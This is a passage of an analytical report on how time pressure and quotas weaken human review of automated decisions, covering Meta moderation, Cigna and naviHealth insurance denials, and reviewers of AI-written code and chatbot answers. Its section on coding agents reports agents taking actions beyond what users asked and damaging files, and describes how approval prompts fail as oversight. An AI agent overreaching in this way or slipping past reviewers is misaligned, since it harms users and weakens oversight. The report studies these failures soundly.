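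The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a June report in the Financial Times that language models had already replaced people for about half of all moderation requests at Meta. The company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It says its models make 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

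If both figures are right, the models are better at telling violations from acceptable posts, not just stricter or more lenient. But the reduction in mistakes is modest. If people were wrong about 8% of posts, roughly the disagreement rate in Phoenix, 13% fewer mistakes would lower the error rate to about 7%. The statement also doesn't explain how Meta decides what counts as a mistake. If Meta compared the models with moderators working to a target, the result doesn't show that the models would make fewer mistakes than moderators with more time.

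Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models could therefore learn any errors that reviewers made because they were hurried or followed an earlier machine's label. A test that used similar decisions as the correct answers would score those errors as correct.

Employees have objected to the speed of the change. In November, several told the Guardian that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). These complaints and Meta's figures could both be accurate,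 because an average across all posts can improve while results in some languages get worse. Smaller teams also make it harder for users to get mistakes corrected.

The moderators who remain will probably see a harder mix of posts. TikTok told Bloomberg that its human moderators now focus on complex cases that are less common and need more context. A daily target set when the queue was full of obvious spam would then leave too little time for each post, as with the radiologist in the earlier example whose software removed the easy scans.

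## Bulk approval of recommended denials in health insurance

Former employees of the US health insurer Cigna said its doctors rejected claims in batches without opening patients' files. At naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group, staff followed individual patients but had a target for staying close to a computer's prediction. Commentators often confuse the two cases, although the companies, software and kinds of pressure were different. The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim refers to Cigna, and the "90% error rate" comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

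### Cigna's batch signatures

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that she rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

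Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness, and flags claims that don't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to a medical director, who signs the denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

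ProPublica reported from internal Cigna spreadsheets that the company's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The spreadsheets listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and monthly scorecards showed how quickly. ProPublica does not explain the calculation, but an average like this is normally the total time divided by the number of claims, so it does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. It implies about 100 hours of work in total, or one minute for each batch of 50.

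Even a brief review of every claim would have required far more doctors. At one minute each, 121,000 claims would take about 2,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for six people. The reviews would also have cost more than they saved. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its officials expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

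Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not keep anyone from receiving care. The system may well both approve and deny claims, since a list that identifies mismatched codes also identifies matching ones. But Cigna had been paying every claim for the nerve test without review, so adding that test to the list could only increase denials.

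PxDx is a doubtful example of automation bias because, by former employees' account, Cigna's process did not include a check that a hurried doctor could skip. The scorecards may have acted as an informal quota, as the researchers' "expectation" did for the smear screeners in Indianapolis, but ProPublica did not report a minimum number of claims, and a doctor with more time would have received the same batches to sign. ProPublica also did not give an error rate. Some of the rejected tests were probably unnecessary, and a simple list could have identified them correctly.

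### naviHealth's 1% target

The UnitedHealth case concerns patients who go to a nursing home to recover after a hospital stay. Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage, a privately run alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. naviHealth manages this recovery care for several Medicare Advantage insurers, including UnitedHealth's own. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how many days the patient will need to stay.

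Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for naviHealth's care coordinators, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stays. In 2022, coordinators had to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. It applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total about 101 days. The 2023 figure also included patients who left early, which the 2022 document did not mention, so the limit may not have tightened as much as it seems.

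One coordinator had 27 patients, and the software predicted 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days, and the 1% allowance would have been less than five days. A single patient who needed an extra week would have exceeded it unless others left early. If the predictions were right on average, but the time patients needed varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days, a coordinator who let everyone stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the target about 46% of the time by chance.

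A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If coordinators missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons. UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so.

Former coordinators said supervisors watched the number closely and people could lose their jobs for missing it. Amber Lynch said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. These accounts come from a few people, and not all of them objected to the software. One supported its use because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to catch infections at home.

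According to UnitedHealth's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. They use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient, and at each review they either authorise a longer stay or refer the case to a medical director. The company says it has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors, and that the directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the prediction.

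UnitedHealth and the former coordinators could both be right about who made the decisions, because a target could lead coordinators to refer more patients around the predicted date even if a doctor signed every denial. How well the doctors' review protects patients depends on how carefully they read the cases. In 2021 naviHealth staff complained about a doctor who kept rejecting their recommendations for longer stays, and a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of that complaint and that it trains its doctors to read every document.

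At least one doctor did refer to the prediction. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". However, Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth.

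### When checking is costly and when disagreement is costly

A volume target makes checking costly, whereas a target for staying near a prediction makes disagreement costly. A coordinator may have all afternoon to read a patient's notes and conclude that he needs another week, but recommending it still hurts her score. If a machine makes E errors, a reviewer checks a share v of its outputs, and she acts on a share g of the errors she finds, then

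errors corrected = E × v × g

Suppose the software gives 20 patients too few days. A rushed coordinator who checks 30% of cases and acts on every error she finds will correct six of them. An unhurried coordinator who checks every case but dares to act on only 30% of the errors will also correct six. Doubling the first coordinator's time might let her correct 12, but more time would not help the second. A coordinator under both pressures, who checks 30% of cases and acts on 30% of the errors she finds, would correct about two.

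Unlike a reviewer with the strong form of automation bias, the second coordinator defers to her employer rather than to the software, which she may not trust. She would therefore learn nothing new from a warning about over-reliance on AI. The two pressures can also reinforce each other, because someone who expects trouble for disagreeing has little reason to look for errors.

naviHealth's coordinators reported both. The one with 27 patients had recently had 40, which would leave 12 minutes per patient in an eight-hour day, and Lynch said that her caseload had made her fall behind. The reporting therefore cannot show how much each pressure contributed.

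Content moderators were also scored on agreement, but with an auditor who looked at the same post. nH Predict makes its estimate near the start of a stay, before anyone knows whether the patient will catch pneumonia. Under the target, only patients who stay longer than predicted count against a coordinator. If staff make patients' stays match the predictions, the predictions will look accurate even when patients go home too soon.

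### What the lawsuits have established

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise in plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth could conceivably show that doctors made every denial and still leave open whether the target influenced which patients they denied.

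So far, the families have mainly won access to evidence. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce records of how it had evaluated and disciplined coordinators since November 2017. The court rejected the company's argument that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only doctors deny coverage. The records may show whether expectations changed after UnitedHealth started using nH Predict for its members in July 2019. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

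That was still undecided in September 2026, when the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The families had not yet asked the court to let them represent everyone affected, according to their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). In a similar suit against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, the court set a deadline of 15 October for the plaintiffs' expert reports on that issue (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Cigna is still fighting a separate suit over PxDx, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

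Government investigators' published findings mostly concern requests to approve care in advance. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a summary by the nursing-home trade group AHCA/NCAL, says federal inspectors found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing home, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. The 1% target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted, so neither comparison measures its effect. UnitedHealth also says its doctors never relied on nH Predict to deny requests made in advance.

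### What reversals on appeal can show

The "90% error rate" is an allegation, and it does not describe nH Predict's predictions. As Potter explains, the families' complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of appeals that succeed and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then

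share of denials that were wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Nobody knows u. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible error rates, if we assume that every appeal reaches the right answer:

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests in advance, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |

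The first row shows almost nothing about the typical denial. The second row, which uses Potter's figures for all insurers, at least shows that a substantial number of denials were overturned, about 300,000 of the 3.2 million that year.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the reversal rate an overestimate of the error rate. But many people with good cases don't appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it. Someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal.

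Appeals also may not reach the right answer. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal because he had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, although his doctor had used the test to document it. An outside reviewer then decided in his favour, seven months after the test. If he had stopped after the first appeal, his denial would have counted as correct. Other appeals may succeed because the patient's doctor sends records that the insurer had never seen, so the first reviewer's decision may have been reasonable.

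Repeated denials make the rate even harder to interpret because one patient can add several reversals to the total. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won appeals against two naviHealth denials within weeks but lost his appeal against a third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. A former coordinator said the company almost always issued another denial soon after a patient won. naviHealth said this could happen because an obstacle to going home had been resolved or because it disagreed with the appeal decision.

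Reversal rates for one kind of claim may not apply to another. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for requests made in advance. She suggested that if PxDx denials had a similar rate, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. But PxDx rejects claims for cheap tests after the fact, and people may appeal those denials for different reasons and with different success.

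Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, because patients do not appeal payments that should have been denied. Even a reliable error rate for denials would not show how much the software or the targets contributed to the errors.

A random sample of decisions would avoid the bias that comes from looking only at denials that patients appeal. Independent doctors could review the patients' records without seeing the prediction or the original decision. With 400 denials, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, not counting error from their own misjudgments. UnitedHealth told the court that it had offered the families records from a random sample of the people they hope to represent, and that the families never responded.

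## Human review of AI-written code, agent actions and chatbot answers

Former coordinators said they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with naviHealth's software. Even a much smaller deterrent, such as a few seconds of typing, can change the decisions of people who check an AI's work.

Pilots, screeners and doctors mostly had to check a warning, a mark or a score. A language model can write a program, answer a question in several hundred words or run a series of commands on someone's computer. Its mistakes often read as smoothly as its correct output, and checking that output can take much longer than checking one alert. The volume of output can also grow faster than an organisation can find reviewers.

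### Checking figures that an AI had extracted

The experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe is the closest to this kind of work. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker decided whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves but based the errors on the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables.

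Each participant checked ten tables. For some participants the first three suggestions were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. The results cover only the last seven, of which four were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right value. Half of all participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

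Participants who had to type a value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to effort. Only answering "incorrect" led to more work, so an unsure participant could save time by accepting the suggestion. Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to avoid follow-up questions. Effort alone could explain both changes, since it discourages mistaken objections as well as justified ones. But having to type the right value may also have made people look for it in the table, and those who found the AI's number there would have dropped their objection.

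The small change in accuracy is the sum of two larger ones. If U is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept and O is the share of right suggestions that they reject, then

change in accuracy = −(4 × change in U + 3 × change in O) / 7

If people accepted wrong suggestions, say, three percentage points more often, they must have rejected right ones about nine points less often for accuracy to rise by two points. As in the drone experiment, overall accuracy alone would not show the rise in accepted errors.

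Participants corrected 82% of suggestions with a mistyped number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% when they had to apply the rules at the bottom of the screen to see that the value did not qualify. Some of this gap may reflect the particular tables used, since there were so few. Still, it fits the worry about fluent mistakes, because a number that breaks a definition looks just like a correct one.

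Three wrong suggestions in a row did not make people more careful afterwards, whereas in the 1993 flight simulation, participants whose system had unreliable spells stayed more alert. The bonus made no difference either. Participants had no time limit, but their fixed payment of £1.95 gave them some reason to hurry. The evidence on whether speed mattered is mixed. The simple correlation between time taken and accuracy was close to zero, but in the statistical model, people who took longer accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

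The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the accepted errors people would have made on their own. To address the effort problem, Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. A reviewer with a quota would then lose no time by rejecting a suggestion.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

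Programmers usually change shared code by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before merging it. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes how these requests piled up when AI made them easy to produce. He helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, which had about 300 open requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. If most of the rise took six weeks, about five more requests arrived each day than the maintainers merged or closed.

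The monthly number of accounts submitting their first request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents and the senders had barely read the results. He used to treat the effort behind a request as a sign of commitment and felt he owed the author a proper review. That stopped making sense once writing a request took far less effort than reviewing one.

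A growing queue puts pressure on reviewers even without a quota, as at DataFusion, where Lamb describes a result that looks like automation bias. Maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests only because a coding agent has approved them. He now reviews approved requests before anyone merges them and asks for changes much more often. He finds code that runs correctly but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause, though he adds that these faults are common in human-written code too.

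The project has made several changes to reduce the load:

- Contributors without special access can have only three requests open at a time.
- The project's policy asks AI agents not to submit anything without meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers close requests sooner if the author ignores comments or replies with unedited AI output.
- Contributors run automated tests on their own accounts, because the project's tests had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start.

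The three-request limit stops one account from flooding the queue but does not cap the total. A hundred newcomers could have 300 requests open between them, and Lamb says the number is still climbing.

Asking authors to revise their work may help more, because it moves some of the effort back to them. In one case, the author cut a request from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about three hours for the long version and half an hour for the short one, though the revisions took several rounds. Lamb's account comes from one maintainer and includes no count of the errors reviewers missed.

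The results of larger studies have several possible explanations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues which found that projects merged code changes co-written with AI faster than human-only ones, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Reviewers may have been less careful with the AI-assisted changes. Those changes may also have been simpler or better, or developers may have settled problems with the AI before anyone else saw the code.

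*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to test whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Salerno and colleagues planted faults in short programs and gave reviewers ten minutes for each. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which reviewers saw the label. They report that reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer but did not review them more thoroughly overall, and that reviewers' behaviour did not match what they said they intended to do. If the ten minutes were tight, reviewers must have spent less time on other parts of the program.

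People wrote all of the code used in that experiment in or before 2021, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label but cannot show whether an AI's mistakes are harder to see.

A reviewer may also read an AI's comments on the code before forming her own view. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI's comments drew their attention to different places, and they found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They also saved no time. A team that judged its reviewers by the number of problems they reported would count this result as an improvement.

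These studies give reasons to expect that a backlog would make people miss more defects in AI-written code, but none of them compared hurried and unhurried reviewers.

### Agents that ask for permission

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. It can ask for permission before each action, which makes the programmer a reviewer who has to make many short decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

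A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests that she refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − b × d − (1 − b) × f

If 1% of requests are harmful, a user who refuses all of them and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of requests. A user who approves every harmful request and refuses 3% of the harmless ones also approves about 97%. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is higher than the actual approval rate.

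The rate also excludes everything people have already allowed. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some or all shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The 39% for plans shows that the same people readily disagree with the agent when they have something they can judge. However, they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, so the figure is not evidence that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

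A planted error gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

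Rarity alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure, because observers in Wolfe's search experiment still found 70% of the rarest targets. Searching was their only task, whereas these testers were trying to finish a coding job that the prompts kept interrupting. The fall from 17% to 5% resembles alert fatigue among doctors. Unless the dangerous command was placed at random, though, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by approving faster from the start.

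The testers had nothing of their own to lose because they worked in a test environment, not on real projects. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding tools, likewise argue that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, and they too were introducing an automated alternative.

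An independent experiment found a higher detection rate than Anthropic's testers achieved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve each action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%) and stopped about 60%. Supervising the agent was their only task, and overreach came up repeatedly, which may have kept them more alert.

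Among the first 94 people included in the analysis, those who wrote rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. When the rules left an overreaching action for the rule writers to decide, they approved it 66.8% of the time. That rate does not prove that writing rules made them careless, because the rules had already filtered which actions they saw.

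Sometimes an approval prompt contains too little information for even a careful reader to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for them to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. To check it, the user would have to open and read the script, which takes far longer than clicking "approve". Because the study covers only reports of damage, it cannot show how often uninformative prompts do no harm.

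Programmers' accounts suggest that they ration their attention. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about agents' permission requests. Almost half said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." But 76.6% of the survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

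Moray would have recommended this kind of rationing to an operator with too many gauges. It works only if people can tell from the prompt which requests need a closer look, and the "setup.py" example shows that they often can't. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. In the survey, only a fifth said they approved by default, while 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

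Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

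That is plausible, but users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than checking. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without asking. People who have completed 750 sessions are self-selected, and presumably found that the agent suited them.

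A programmer who steps in late can undo a badly written function but not the deletion of a database. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a separate sample of agents' work were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon would take about four irreversible ones.

### Rating chatbot answers against a timer

Technology companies also pay people to judge what their chatbots write. In September 2025, The Guardian reported on the thousands of workers who rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini, through the contractor GlobalLogic. Ten of Google's AI trainers described disillusionment and increasingly tight deadlines. According to the report, one of them had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per answer. Another had to complete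 dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

These timers limit each task separately, unlike a daily quota. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at 240 words a minute, which left 28 minutes for checking facts under the old timer and 13 under the new one. If an answer makes ten factual claims and each takes two minutes to verify, the rater could check all ten under the old timer but only six under the new one.

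OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes an earlier Bloomberg report, based on documents and interviews with six contract workers, that some tasks allowed as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Workers without specific expertise judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. A rater who doesn't know the subject has to look up almost everything, and if she runs out of time, she has little reason to doubt a confident, well-written answer. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that one rater felt pressed to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

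Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not directly affect its models. Hurried ratings could make that measurement too favourable. If 10% of the claims in chatbot answers were false, and raters checked six claims in ten and accepted the rest, they would record an error rate of 6%. Halving the time for each task would make the chatbot look more accurate without any change to its answers.

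According to *Google contractor GlobalLogic laid off over 200 AI raters in August* (2025), Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. The layoffs followed unrest among the workers, and two contractors filed complaints with the US labour relations board alleging retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Google did not address the length of the timers in either of its replies. The workers' accounts are good evidence that deadlines became shorter for some of them, but they do not include counts of the errors that raters missed before and after the change.

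### A newsroom where reporters check summaries of their own stories

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which people still check AI output despite the volume. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 daily articles. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

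At *Bergens Tidende*, a regional paper, AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the story's reporter checks it. Jan Stian Vold, an editor there, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes. An editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. The reporter saves time, but the paper as a whole may save very little on a difficult story unless an editor would have read the handwritten version anyway.

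Vold guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix, mostly because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing, and says the AI almost never invents facts. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake that it has published this way. These claims rest on errors that somebody noticed. Neither newspaper has planted errors to measure how many its staff miss, and Vold's times are estimates. At VG, the second model may also make errors rarer among the suggestions that journalists see, which would make the remaining errors easier to miss because of the prevalence effect.

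Trattner discloses that the research centre he runs receives money from both *Bergens Tidende* and VG's owner, but his explanation is convincing. Checking a summary takes little effort for the person who did the original work, because she already knows what it should contain. He contrasts this with surveys in which office workers reported spending nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them on rework. These workers often have to check documents on matters they did not handle themselves.

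Programmers who use agents may be closer to those office workers than to the reporters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with coding agents did better at first but understood the code less well. DataFusion's maintainers cannot assume that the person who submitted a request knows what is in it. If *Bergens Tidende* let AI write its stories, which it currently does not, its reporters would have to check the facts as well as the summary, and a few seconds would no longer be enough time.

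## A worked calculation of what a review quota does

The harm a quota does depends on how quickly the chance of catching an error rises with the time spent looking. Engineers have modelled this since the 1970s, when Colin Drury studied the inspection of sheet metal. Koller, Drury and Schwaninger (2009), in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, applied his formula to airport security:

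chance of catching an error within t seconds = P × (1 − e^(−(t − n) / s))

Here n is the non-search time, s is the mean search time and P is the detection rate with unlimited time. For a reviewer checking documents, illustrative values might be n = 20, s = 60 and P = 0.95, which give

chance = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−(t − 20) / 60)), for t above 20

The 20 seconds cover everything except searching, such as opening the document, judging whether a suspicious detail is wrong and recording the decision. The 60 seconds are the average time to find an error once the search has begun. After one minute of searching, she has found 63% of the errors she could ever find, and after two minutes 86%, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The ceiling of 0.95 means that she would miss 5% of errors however long she searched, because she would see them and think they were correct.

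Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger (2006), in *Two-component model of security inspection*, explain that errors on the rising part of the curve come from too little searching, while those that remain on the plateau come from wrong decisions. More time reduces only the search errors.

The formula fitted airport screeners' response times well, with an average r² for correctly detected threats of 0.96 among Koller's 193 screeners and 0.82 among Ghylin's 416. But the researchers fitted it to the times at which screeners chose to answer, and nobody compared a short time limit with a long one. The fit supports the general shape of the curve but doesn't prove that people with a deadline would follow it.

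### From 100 items a day to 800

Suppose the reviewer works for seven hours, or 25,200 seconds, and divides her time equally between items, 2% of which contain an error. With a quota of 400 items, she has 63 seconds for each. Subtracting the 20 seconds of non-search time leaves 43 for searching, so her chance of catching an error is 0.95 × (1 − e^(−43/60)), or 49%. On average, she catches 3.9 of the day's eight errors.

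| Items per day | Seconds per item | Detection rate | Errors present | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 252 | 93% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 126 | 79% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 63 | 49% | 8 | 3.9 |
| 600 | 42 | 29% | 12 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 31.5 | 17% | 16 | 2.7 |

Raising the quota from 100 to 400 items roughly doubles the number of errors she catches but lowers the share she catches. Beyond about 400, she catches fewer errors in total as the quota rises. At 1,260 items, she has exactly 20 seconds for each and catches no errors, though all 1,260 would be recorded as reviewed.

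The total falls because of the non-search time. It takes up 8% of her day at 100 items and 63% at 800. If it were zero, she would catch 4.9 errors at 400 items and 6.2 at 800, and a higher quota would always catch more. The time per item that catches the most errors in a day satisfies

e^((t − n) / s) = 1 + t / s

With these values, t is about 63 seconds. An employer who wants reviewers to handle more items could therefore start by cutting the time they spend on forms and slow software. Reducing non-search time from 20 seconds to 10 would raise the catch at 800 items from 2.7 to 4.6.

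The peak also depends on how people search. The formula assumes that the reviewer searches at random and may return to places she has already checked. Suppose she instead reads each item once from start to finish in 120 seconds, so that finding an error still takes 60 seconds on average. Every second of reading is equally useful until she reaches the end, so she catches the most errors by finishing each item, which takes 140 seconds in all and allows 180 items a day. She would catch 3.4 errors at 180 items, 2.7 at 400 and 1.5 at 800. Ghylin and colleagues say the random model usually fits inspection data well, but someone reading a contract line by line may be closer to the second case.

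### When 800 items arrive

If 800 items arrive in a day, a single reviewer who rushes through them all catches 2.7 of the 16 errors. If she picks 400 at random, spends 63 seconds on each and leaves the rest unreviewed, she catches 3.9, almost 50% more.

Neither policy is good, since at least 12 errors get through either way. Adding a second reviewer would help far more, because two people with 400 items each would catch 7.8 errors, nearly three times as many as one person rushing through 800. Sampling also lets everyone know which items nobody has checked, whereas after a rushed review all 800 carry a reviewer's approval. Sampling is not an option where the law or the stakes require someone to check every item, as with smear slides.

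She can catch more errors than she would by checking a random half if a risk score indicates which items are likely to be wrong. Suppose 80% of the errors are in the riskier half and 60% are in the riskiest quarter. Checking the riskier half would catch 6.2 errors. Checking only the riskiest quarter, at 126 seconds per item, would catch 7.6. The better the score, the more she gains by spending longer on fewer items.

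Even a poor risk score can be good enough, because checking only the half of the items it ranks as riskier catches more errors than rushing through all of them, as long as that half contains more than about 34% of the errors. A score can fall below that level if it comes from the machine that made the errors, because the machine may assign its highest confidence to its worst mistakes. Checking a few randomly chosen items from the low-risk half would show whether errors were collecting there.

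### If the machine makes fewer errors

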